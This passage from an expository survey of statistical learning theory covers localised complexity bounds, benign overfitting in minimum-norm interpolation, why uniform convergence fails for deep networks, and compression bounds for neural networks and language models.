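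When overfitting is not benign, a local complexity can still give the exact risk. Write s² for the excess risk and R_n(s) for the complexity of the predictors in the class within root-mean-square distance s of w*. The sharp bound becomes

√(σ² + s²) ≤ √L̂(w) + R_n(s).

For least squares with d < n features, R_n(s) is about s√(d/n). If n = 2d, the training error is about σ²/2, and the only s that satisfies the inequality is s = σ. This gives a risk of 2σ², which is correct in the limit. If d is much smaller than n, the same calculation gives the usual excess risk of dσ²/n. Zhou and colleagues show that this local bound is nearly exact for ERM on any convex class of linear predictors with Gaussian inputs.

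### Losses whose square root is Lipschitz

These bounds compare the square roots of the risk and the training error. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, explain why. For a Lipschitz loss, the complexity of the class limits the difference between risk and empirical risk. If the square root of the loss is Lipschitz, the complexity limits the difference between their square roots. For Gaussian inputs and a non-negative loss f such that √f has slope at most √H,

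√((1 − ε)·L(w)) ≤ √L̂(w) + √H·R_n.

This condition is closely related to smoothness. The square root of an H-smooth, non-negative loss has slope at most √H, as the section on the log³ n factor showed. Srebro and colleagues' lemma and the new theorem both require only this slope bound, which a loss can satisfy without being smooth.

One example is phase retrieval, where the task is to learn w* from noisy measurements of |⟨w*, x⟩|. The loss (|t| − y)² has a kink at t = 0, but its square root has slope at most 1. The absolute loss does not qualify, because the slope of the square root of |t − y| is unbounded near t = y. This agrees with the earlier example, where learning with absolute loss was slow even though L* = 0.

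The theorem allows the label to depend in any way on a few linear combinations of the features and on independent noise. It requires that the loss rarely be much larger than its mean. The error term ε is of order √((h·log(n/h) + log(1/δ))/n), where h is a VC dimension that depends on the number of these combinations but not on d. Despite the logarithm of n, ε tends to zero as n grows.

A predictor that fits the data exactly has zero training error under many losses, but often its risk is close to optimal under only one of them. Suppose the labels y are never negative and we predict max(t, 0), where t is the output of a linear model. Then a positive label is fitted only when t = y, but a label of zero is fitted by any t ≤ 0. Zhou, Dai and colleagues show that the minimum-norm interpolator approaches the lowest possible risk for the loss that equals (t − y)² when y > 0 and max(t, 0)² when y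 = 0. The more obvious loss, (max(t, 0) − y)², generally has a different minimiser.

### Bounds based only on the predictor and the sample size

In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) prove a result that seems to contradict the sharp bound. They consider bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the learned predictor, n and δ, and that hold for all sub-Gaussian distributions of a fixed scale. They also make the mild assumption that the bound does not get much worse when the sample size increases by a factor of up to 2. For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which ŵ has excess risk of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

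The proof uses two distributions that produce the same predictor. The first samples uniformly from a fixed list of 10,000 inputs, which were themselves drawn from a Gaussian distribution for which overfitting is benign. A sample of about 10,000 examples then contains about 6,300 distinct inputs, of which about 3,700 appear once. At each of those 3,700, ŵ reproduces a single noisy label, which adds σ² to the risk there. These inputs make up 37% of the list, so the excess risk is at least 0.37σ².

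When an input appears several times, the minimum-norm solution depends only on the average of its labels. About 6,300 examples with fresh Gaussian inputs and labels averaged in the same way would therefore give the same distribution of predictors. On this second distribution, new inputs almost never resemble the training inputs, so the overfitting is benign. A bound based on the predictor and a sample size of 6,300 or 10,000 cannot distinguish the two cases, so if it is valid for the first distribution, it must be loose for the second.

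Koehler and colleagues point out that their result avoids this conclusion because it uses the training error and bounds L − L̂ instead of the excess risk L − σ². The example shows why both matter. On the first distribution, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so the training error is about 0.37σ². On the second, the training error is zero and the sharp bound gives a risk of 0.77σ², exactly the noise level of the averaged labels. Converting this into a bound on the excess risk would require knowing that noise level. For the first distribution, the formula gives 1.70σ² and the true risk is 1.48σ², so the inequality holds there too, although the theorem does not cover inputs from a fixed list.

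### Beyond Gaussian inputs

Experiments in the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sharp bound holds for many non-Gaussian inputs, but Zhou, Dai and colleagues give a counterexample. The useful feature x_1 is standard normal, and the weak features are normal variables multiplied by h = 1 + |x_1|, so they are uncorrelated with x_1 but their size depends on it. When y = h², the Gaussian formula bounds the minimum-norm interpolator's risk by (E[h²])² ≈ 12.9, but every linear predictor has a risk of at least E[h⁴] ≈ 19.6. Dividing each example's loss by h² gives a valid version of the bound.

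*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves benign overfitting for independent sub-Gaussian features, which need not be normal, and for other norms as well. The ℓ_p norm of w is (∑|w_i|^p)^(1/p), and the ℓ_∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. The choice of norm matters because Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, favours interpolators with a small ℓ_∞ norm in some settings.

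Suppose there are k useful features and N weak ones with variance v each, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p > 1, the minimum-ℓ_p-norm interpolator overfits benignly if k is much smaller than n and, up to logarithms,

v·N^(2/q)·k^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1).

For p = 2, the condition is Tr Σ ≪ n ≪ N, as before. For p = ∞, the condition becomes v·N² ≪ n ≪ N. With 10 million weak features and n = 10,000, each variance would then have to be far below 10^−10.

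The proof first finds the norm the weak features need to fit a given vector of residuals, the label errors left after using only the useful features. By a central limit argument, this norm is almost proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals for every p > 1. The minimum-norm interpolator's weights on the useful features are therefore set much as they are in least squares. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem applies to the minimum-norm interpolator itself, so it does not extend the sharp bound to every low-norm predictor.

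The argument relies on the fact that fitting the noise takes a larger norm than fitting the signal. In the example, the norms are 10 for the noise and 1 for the signal. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) explicitly assumes a similar comparison for more general function spaces.

Koehler and colleagues proved that the minimum-ℓ_1-norm interpolator can overfit benignly with Gaussian inputs when the dimension is exponentially large. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian features with features that are +s or −s with equal probability. If the dimension d exceeds 2n·2^n, these weak features very likely contain every possible pattern of signs across the n samples. The ℓ_1 norm needed to fit the residuals is then the largest residual divided by s, so a few extreme noise values determine the weight on the useful feature. For a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution,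 the excess risk is at least σ²·ln n/9 with probability at least 1/5. This lower bound grows with n and is 0.33σ² for n = 20 and about 42 million features. Because the factor ln n appears in a lower bound on the error, a better proof cannot remove it.

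## Deep neural networks with fewer and with more parameters than data

The sharp bound for linear regression relies on Gaussian inputs and on predictions that are linear in the weights. A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so most of the theory of networks again uses covering numbers and fixed points.

A network passes its input through several layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(t, 0). The last layer returns a weighted sum without applying an activation function. Let W be the number of weights, including the constants, and J the number of layers. Localisation works much as it does for VC classes when W·J is far below n, but fails completely when the network can fit any labels.

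### Counting weights

We can cover a class of networks by rounding their weights. Suppose that inputs lie between −1 and 1, weights lie between −A and A with A ≥ 1, and no layer has more than U units. If we change every weight by at most η, each layer's output shifts slightly, and every later layer can multiply that shift by up to A·U. Adding up the layers, the network's output changes by at most

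η·J·(A(U + 1))^J.

To keep this below ε, η has to be exponentially small in the depth J, so the number of digits we need for each weight grows in proportion to J. The result is

ln N(ε) ≤ c·W·J·ln(J·A(U + 1)/ε),

which Lu states in the lecture note *Empirical Process* for sparse networks, where W counts only the non-zero weights. With 5 layers of 100 units, A = 1 and ε = 0.01, the rounding takes about 42 bits per weight.

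As with VC classes, we stop Dudley's integral at radius √r and solve for the fixed point. This gives r* of order W·J·ln(J·A·U·n)/n, which is of order (ln n)/n for a network of fixed size. *Fitted value iteration methods for bicausal optimal transport* (Bayraktar and Han, 2023) uses a fixed point of this order to analyse networks that estimate the cost of transforming one random process into another.

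Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, place no limit on the size of the weights. They use the pseudo-dimension, which is the fat-shattering dimension at arbitrarily small scales. For ReLU networks it is at most of order W·J·ln W, and for some architectures at least of order W·J·ln(W/J). Converting it into covering numbers adds another logarithm, so r* is of order

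W·J·ln W·ln n/n.

Networks do not form a convex class, so the convexity argument for kernel regression does not give the Bernstein condition. Farrell and colleagues instead compare the learned network f̂ with f*, the best function of any kind. Under squared loss f* is the mean of y given x, and the excess risk of f over f* is exactly P(f − f*)². The price is an approximation error a, the largest distance between a possible target f* and the network closest to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, when n is large enough,

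P(f̂ − f*)² ≤ C·(W·J·ln W·ln n/n + (ln ln n + τ)/n + a²).

The theorem also covers logistic regression, but it requires bounded targets and assumes that f̂ is an exact minimiser among networks with bounded outputs. The ln ln n comes from a union bound over shells around f*.

### Regression rates and their log factors

A larger network approximates f* better but has a larger r*. Balancing the approximation error against r* gives a rate that depends on the number of inputs d and the smoothness s, which is the number of bounded derivatives of f*. The table shows three architectures that Farrell and colleagues consider.

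| Architecture | W | J | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | n^(d/(s+d))·ln⁵ n | ln n | n^(−s/(s+d))·ln⁸ n |
| Special connections | n^(d/(2s+d))·ln n | ln n | n^(−2s/(2s+d))·ln⁴ n |
| Fixed width, s = 1 | n^(d/(2(2+d))) | n^(d/(2(2+d))) | n^(−2/(2+d))·ln² n |

We can check the powers of the logarithm by multiplying W, J, ln W and ln n. The fully connected network has eight logarithms, five from W and one from each of the other factors. The special architecture has four, one from each factor. In the fixed-width network, W and J contribute none, so only the two from the pseudo-dimension and the covering numbers remain.

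Charles Stone's optimal rate for functions of smoothness s is n^(−2s/(2s+d)), with no logarithm. So the learning problem does not require the ln⁴ n in the bound for the special architecture, which comes from the way the networks approximate f* and from the proof. The bound for the fully connected network also has a worse power of n. Farrell and colleagues attribute this to the available approximation results and expect their theorem to improve automatically if better ones appear.

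The logarithms matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes. If s = d and n = 1 million, n^(−s/(s+d)) is 0.001, but ln⁸ n is 1.3 billion. Ignoring constants, the prescribed network would have 500 million weights, far more than the number of examples, and the bound would fall below 1 only at about 10^29 examples. With the special architecture, the bound falls below 1 at about 24 million examples.

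Farrell and colleagues use the network to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. Their method requires the network's squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n. A global bound cannot show this, but the localised rate for fully connected networks does when s > d. In simulations with 20 and 100 covariates, their confidence intervals contained the true effect in 90% to 96% of runs.

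When d is large, even the optimal rate is slow unless f* has more structure. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes that f* is a composition of simpler functions and shows that sparse networks reach the optimal rate up to powers of log n. For example, if f* is a sum of 100 functions, each with a single input and s = 2, the rate is n^(−4/5), the same power as for one input. At n = 1 million this is 0.000016, while the general formula with d = 100 gives 0.59.

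A recent application is off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to predict how well another would perform. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes by giving a ReLU network the quantile level as an additional input. They prove that this takes no more data than value-based methods need for the mean alone. The quantile loss has a kink at zero, so the smooth-loss theorem does not apply. In each round, the method trains a new network on targets generated by the previous one, using a separate part of the data.

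### A class that fits any labels

If the class can fit every labelling of the n training inputs, then under the zero-one loss it can also produce every pattern of correct and incorrect answers on the sample.

Consider the predictors that err on at most a fraction r of the examples. To match a given sequence of random signs, we choose a predictor that errs only where the sign is +1, on as many of those examples as the limit allows. About half the signs are +1, so

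R̂_n({losses of h: L̂(h) ≤ r}) ≈ min(r, 1/2).

At n = 10,000 and r = 1/2, the exact value is 0.498.

Let ψ be the sub-root function in the localisation theorem, with fixed point r*. The theorem requires ψ(r) to be at least the local complexity, which equals r for r up to almost 1/2. Since ψ(r) is less than r above r*, r* cannot be much below 1/2. The complexity term 704K·r* is then about 352K, or about 3K with the smaller star-hull constant. An error rate never exceeds 1, so neither value gives a useful bound on it.

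This calculation selects predictors by their empirical risk. Selecting them by their risk, as the theorem does, makes the local complexity larger for flexible networks. A network can classify almost all inputs correctly and err only in tiny regions around chosen training examples. These regions can be made small enough for the network to lie in any given ball around the perfect predictor. If the class contains all such networks, the local complexity is 1/2 for every r > 0.

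The class also contains networks that fit the training labels but are wrong almost everywhere else. Any bound that holds for the entire class must also hold for these networks, so a better proof would not help. A useful bound must therefore depend on which networks the training algorithm finds.

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that this situation arises in practice. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in the ten-class CIFAR-10 data set with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached zero training error, but did no better than chance on new images. The same architecture, trained on the true labels without explicit regularisation, also reached zero training error but classified about 86% of new images correctly. The fixed point for the class of all networks with this architecture is the same in both experiments, so it cannot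 explain the difference in accuracy on new images.

### Norm-based bounds

One response is to measure the size of the trained weights instead of counting them. With inputs of length at most X, margin γ and U units per layer, a typical bound on the error rate is the training margin error plus a term of order

(X·J·√U/(γ√n))·(product of the layers' spectral norms)·Δ.

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Δ combines, across layers, the distance each layer's weights have moved from their random starting values, divided by that layer's spectral norm.

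The product makes these bounds grow exponentially with depth. For example, if X = 10, J = 5, U = 1,024, γ = 10, n = 60,000, Δ = 1 and every layer has spectral norm 3, the term is about 160 before constants and logarithms. The fast-rate margin bound for smooth losses would be even larger because it squares this term.

The bounds can also grow with n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a network with J = 5 and U = 1,024 on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had margin at least 10. As n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error is 3.3 times smaller and the bound is 6.6 times larger.

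The growth comes from the norms. The distance from the starting weights grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew like n. If all five layers contribute equally to the product's growth, each spectral norm grows like n^0.2, and so does Δ. The bound then grows like n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7, close to the observed exponent.

Moving the centre of the norm ball, as localisation does, would not solve this. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independent data sets, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports experiments that gave no strong evidence for another possible cause, that margins are unusual only close to the training examples.

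### A good classifier that fails on an equally likely sample

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem is uniform convergence itself, meaning bounds on the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over a class. Their main example is a linear classifier.

Each input has two parts. The first part is 2y·u, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The second part, z, is pure noise, made up of D independent normal variables with variance 32/D. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent gives weights 2n·u on the first part and Σ_i y_i z_i on the second.

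On every input, the first part contributes 4 to the margin. On a training example, the noise adds its own squared length, about 32, so the margin is about 36. On a new input, the noise contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). For n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, the standard deviation is about 1, so the error rate is about 0.00004.

If we reverse the sign of z in every training example, as in the regression version of this argument, the new sample is exactly as likely as the original. The classifier learned from the original sample has margin 4 − 32 = −28 on each new example, so it misclassifies all of them. Its empirical risk on the new sample is 1, although its risk is close to zero.

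Every two-sided bound fails because of this, however small we make the class. Suppose we restrict the class to the classifiers that the algorithm learns from some set of typical samples, and require the bound to hold only on those samples. If that set has probability at least 3/4, it contains some sample together with its reversed version. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that when D exceeds n by a large enough logarithmic factor, the classifier has risk at most ε with high probability, but the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

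The usual norm-based bound fails here for the same reason. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so with γ = 36 the complexity term for the ramp loss is 1.9 at every n.

The effect also appears in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training example to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally likely sample, and the network misclassified every example in it.

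### The same failure under localisation

Bartlett and colleagues' localisation theorem has a counterpart in the opposite direction with the same r* and the same constants, which Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) quote in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*. For the zero-one loss, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

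L̂(h) ≤ ((K + 1)/K)·L(h) + 704K·r* + (11 + 26K)τ/n.

On the reversed sample, the left side is 1 and L(h) is at most ε, so the last two terms must sum to at least 1 − 2ε. The original theorem bounds the risk by the training error plus these two terms, so its bound is also at least 1 − 2ε. This holds for any fixed class that contains the classifiers learned from most samples.

The failure also shows up in the local complexity. Suppose we reverse the noise in an arbitrary subset of the sample instead of in every example. The classifier learned from this modified sample errs on exactly that subset of the original sample, and still has risk at most ε. The class therefore produces almost every pattern of errors, even though every classifier in it has risk at most ε. Its local complexity is close to 1/2 for every r ≥ ε, so r* is again about 1/2.

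Rademacher complexity is large whether predictors do much better on the sample than on new data, which is harmful, or much worse, which is harmless. It cannot distinguish the two cases because the signs σ and −σ are equally likely. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss, as in the local-entropy proof for VC classes, only lowers the value here from 1/2 to (1 − c)/2, where c < 1 is the size of the penalty.

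### One-sided bounds and surrogates

A bound on L(h) − L̂(h) alone would avoid the problem. In the linear example, every classifier in the restricted class has risk at most ε, so L(h) − L̂(h) is also at most ε, but this bound is trivial because we restricted the class using the risk we wanted to bound. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but say that existing tools are not easy to make one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, although usually stated as one-sided, fail in their examples. The sharp bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs shows that useful one-sided bounds are possible, at least in that setting.

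Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor Q that resembles the learned predictor ĥ but depends less on the details of the sample. They split the expected gap into three parts:

E[L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] = E[L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + E[L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ)].

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. The other two parts compare ĥ with Q on average, so they can be small even if some predictor in the class has a large generalisation gap.

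In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except on the opposites of training inputs, which have every bit flipped. It makes no training errors, and with 100 bits and n = 10,000 its risk is below 10^−26. But it misclassifies every input in the sample made up of these opposites, which is just as likely as the original sample, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

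The surrogate is the average of the classifiers obtained by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random. It has almost the same risk as ĥ, but its expected error on the opposite sample is only about 2^(−k). With k = 30, Negrea and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected gap between risk and training error for the original classifier by 0.00013.

For linear regression that fits noisy data exactly, they use the interpolator of the noiseless labels as the surrogate. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, we could drop the weights on the noise. The remaining classifier has very few parameters, and a direct calculation shows that its risk is close to the original's. But each of these surrogates requires detailed knowledge of the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained deep networks also combine a simple decision boundary with small fluctuations specific to the sample,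 but finding such a decomposition for a real network is harder.

### What cross-entropy and network weights do to the assumptions

Most classification networks minimise the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is unbounded, but localisation requires a finite range b. One solution is to mix the network's probabilities with a small amount of the uniform distribution. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, mixing in 2% of the uniform distribution limits the loss to 14.7. Limiting the range does not fix the weak curvature at confident predictions.

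The bound also grows with the number of outputs. Foster and Rakhlin's contraction inequality has a factor of √K for K outputs, which is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The fast term in the smooth-loss theorem uses the square of the complexity, so its factor would be K, or 50,000.

Cross-entropy is smooth as a function of the network's outputs, which is all that Srebro and colleagues' theorem requires. The methods that removed log³ n also require the loss to be smooth and convex in the weights. Even a network with one unit per layer and no activation function, which predicts w_1·w_2·x, fails both conditions. At x = y = 1, its squared loss is (w_1w_2 − 1)². The second derivative with respect to w_1 is 2w_2², which is unbounded, so the loss is not smooth. It is not convex either, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but equals 1 halfway between them. For deep networks we therefore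 keep both the log³ n and the large Rademacher complexity.

### Wide networks near their starting weights

Localisation works better when training hardly moves the weights. Some very wide networks can fit their data in this way, which researchers call lazy training. If w_0 are the starting weights, the network is then close to its linear approximation,

h_w(x) ≈ h_{w_0}(x) + ⟨∇h_{w_0}(x), w − w_0⟩,

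where the gradient is with respect to the weights. This is a linear predictor whose features are the entries of the gradient. The corresponding kernel, k(x, x′) = ⟨∇h_{w_0}(x), ∇h_{w_0}(x′)⟩, is the neural tangent kernel.

The results on kernel regression now apply, and r* depends on the eigenvalues of this kernel instead of the number of weights. If the gradients have length at most X and the weights move by at most B, the complexity of the linear part is at most BX/√n. A class that can match every sequence of signs has complexity at least 1, so fitting arbitrary labels requires B ≥ √n/X. For large n, a ball of fixed radius excludes the predictors that made r* at least 1/2.

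Singh and colleagues use lazy training to measure how much a classifier depends on each input variable. Retraining the network without each variable in turn would take a lot of computation, so they train it once and fit a penalised logistic regression to its gradient features. Their statistical test requires an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. An earlier analysis of the method for regression showed only that the error is of order 1/√n, and localisation gives the faster rate. The kernel rates for polynomially decaying eigenvalues are faster than 1/√n. Their theory assumes a certain decay of the eigenvalues, which they check in simulations.

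Early stopping has a similar effect. Suppose we run gradient descent on the squared loss with a small step size η, and let T be η times the number of steps. In the direction of the i-th eigenvector of the normalised Gram matrix, the predictor has then fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−Tλ̂_i) of the data, signal and noise alike. If f* has norm at most 1 and the noise has variance v, the two sources of error on the training inputs are

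- unfitted signal, at most 1/(2eT);
- fitted noise, at most (v/n) Σ_i min(1, Tλ̂_i).

Setting T = 1/r and making the noise term equal to r gives

r² = (v/n) Σ_i min(r, λ̂_i).

This is the fixed-point equation for kernel classes with v in place of the constant 2. So the right stopping time T is about 1/r*, and the expected squared error on the training inputs is then at most 1.2r*. Stopping much later fits more noise, and stopping much earlier leaves too much of the signal unfitted. Garvesh Raskutti, Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu based a data-dependent stopping rule on this local complexity in 2014. With λ̂_i = i^(−2), v = 1 and n = 1 million, r* is 0.00016 and T is about 6,300.

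These results describe a network whose features stay fixed at their starting values. In practice, features usually change during training, and the linear approximation then no longer holds. Nagarajan and Kolter note that the strong width-independent bounds for two-layer ReLU networks need a carefully chosen small learning rate or a large batch size.

### Counting bits instead of weights

Compression bounds make no assumption about how far the weights move. Fix a code for predictors before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another, and let C be the number of bits in the description of h. If h has risk above e, it makes no training errors with probability at most (1 − e)^n. Allowing h a failure probability of δ·2^(−C), we can take a union bound over all predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with zero training error has

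err(h) ≤ (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

This is a fast rate with no logarithm of n. The bound can also be smaller for networks that fit true labels than for those that fit random ones. Describing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits on average, while a network that has learned a simple rule may have a much shorter description.

The MNIST network above has about 4 million weights. Storing each with 32 bits makes the bound about 1,500 at n = 60,000. To lower the bound to 0.1, we would have to compress the network to about 8,700 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. Compressing it this much usually changes its predictions, and the bound then applies only to the compressed network.

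Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier cannot be compressed enough to give a useful compression bound. A fixed predictor with risk ε misclassifies every example in a new sample of n examples with probability ε^n, yet the learned classifier misclassifies every example in the reversed sample. If C bits are enough to describe the learned classifier for most samples, there must be at least about ε^(−n) different descriptions. C is therefore at least about n·log₂(1/ε), and the compression bound is at least about ln(1/ε), which is about 10 when ε = 0.00004.

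Large language models are more favourable in one respect, because their training data may contain more tokens than the model has weights. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved the first non-vacuous compression bounds for such models in 2024. Suppose we train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens and compress it to 2 bits per weight. Then C·ln 2/n is about 0.01. If the loss is at most 14.7, a Hoeffding-type bound allows a gap of about 1.0 between the expected loss and the training loss. If the loss also has variance 4, a Bernstein-type bound allows a gap of only 0.33.

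Successive tokens are not independent, so these calculations need versions of the inequalities for dependent sequences. Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for language models using a version of Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's to such sequences. They found that as models and data grow in the usual proportion, the number of weights per token stays constant, but the variance of the loss and the error from compression both fall, so the bound tightens. Like localisation, the bound uses variance, but it depends on the model's description length instead of the complexity of a class.

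Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider it still unclear whether existing explanations of why models do not overfit apply to practical networks. They also point out that these explanations do not account for the low training error. One of their examples uses arithmetic modulo 19, with inputs and outputs from 0 to 18, and the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The linear functions a_1x + a_0 form a class of 361 members, exactly one of which fits the data. The same is true of the functions x³ − 4x² + a_1x + a_0. The two fitted functions predict f(0) = 0 and f(0) = 9 respectively. Either class, if fixed in advance, is small enough to give the same protection against overfitting, so a bound based only on class size cannot justify preferring one prediction.
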